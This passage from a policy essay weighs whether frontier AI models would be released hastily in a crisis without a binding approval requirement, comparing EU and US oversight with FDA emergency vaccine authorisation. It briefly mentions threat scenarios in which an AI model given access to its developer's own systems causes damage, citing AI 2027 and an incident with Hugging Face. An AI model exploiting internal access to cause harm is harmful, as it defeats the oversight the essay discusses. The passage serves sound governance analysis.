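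If the model then causes harm, investigators will find the evaluator's report, the memo, perhaps the minutes of the meeting, and a safety framework that somebody interpreted leniently, but no emergency declaration or signed waiver for the release. The Commission will send questions if the model was available in Europe, and California's attorney general may ask whether the company followed its framework. A story could also put the decision that leads to the harm months earlier, when the company first gave the model access to its own systems. That would be closer to *AI 2027* and to OpenAI's real accident with Hugging Face, where the worst damage came from a model the company never meant to release.

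The argument that there is no binding approval requirement to waive mostly doesn't address the fear behind these scenarios, which is that people in a crisis will accept a model they would otherwise have tested for longer. They may do so whether or not this legally counts as a waiver. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models at some disadvantage to themselves, but neither did so while an attack was under way and the government wanted the model released. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under that kind of pressure.

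The argument also does not show that an emergency is safer without an approval requirement. When the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine under its emergency powers, it lowered the standard of evidence but still required the vaccine to meet one. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model in 2026 is the EU requirement that developers evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but the developer is the first to judge whether it has done enough. In the United States, a developer with 48 hours to test a model could decide for itself how much testing was enough.
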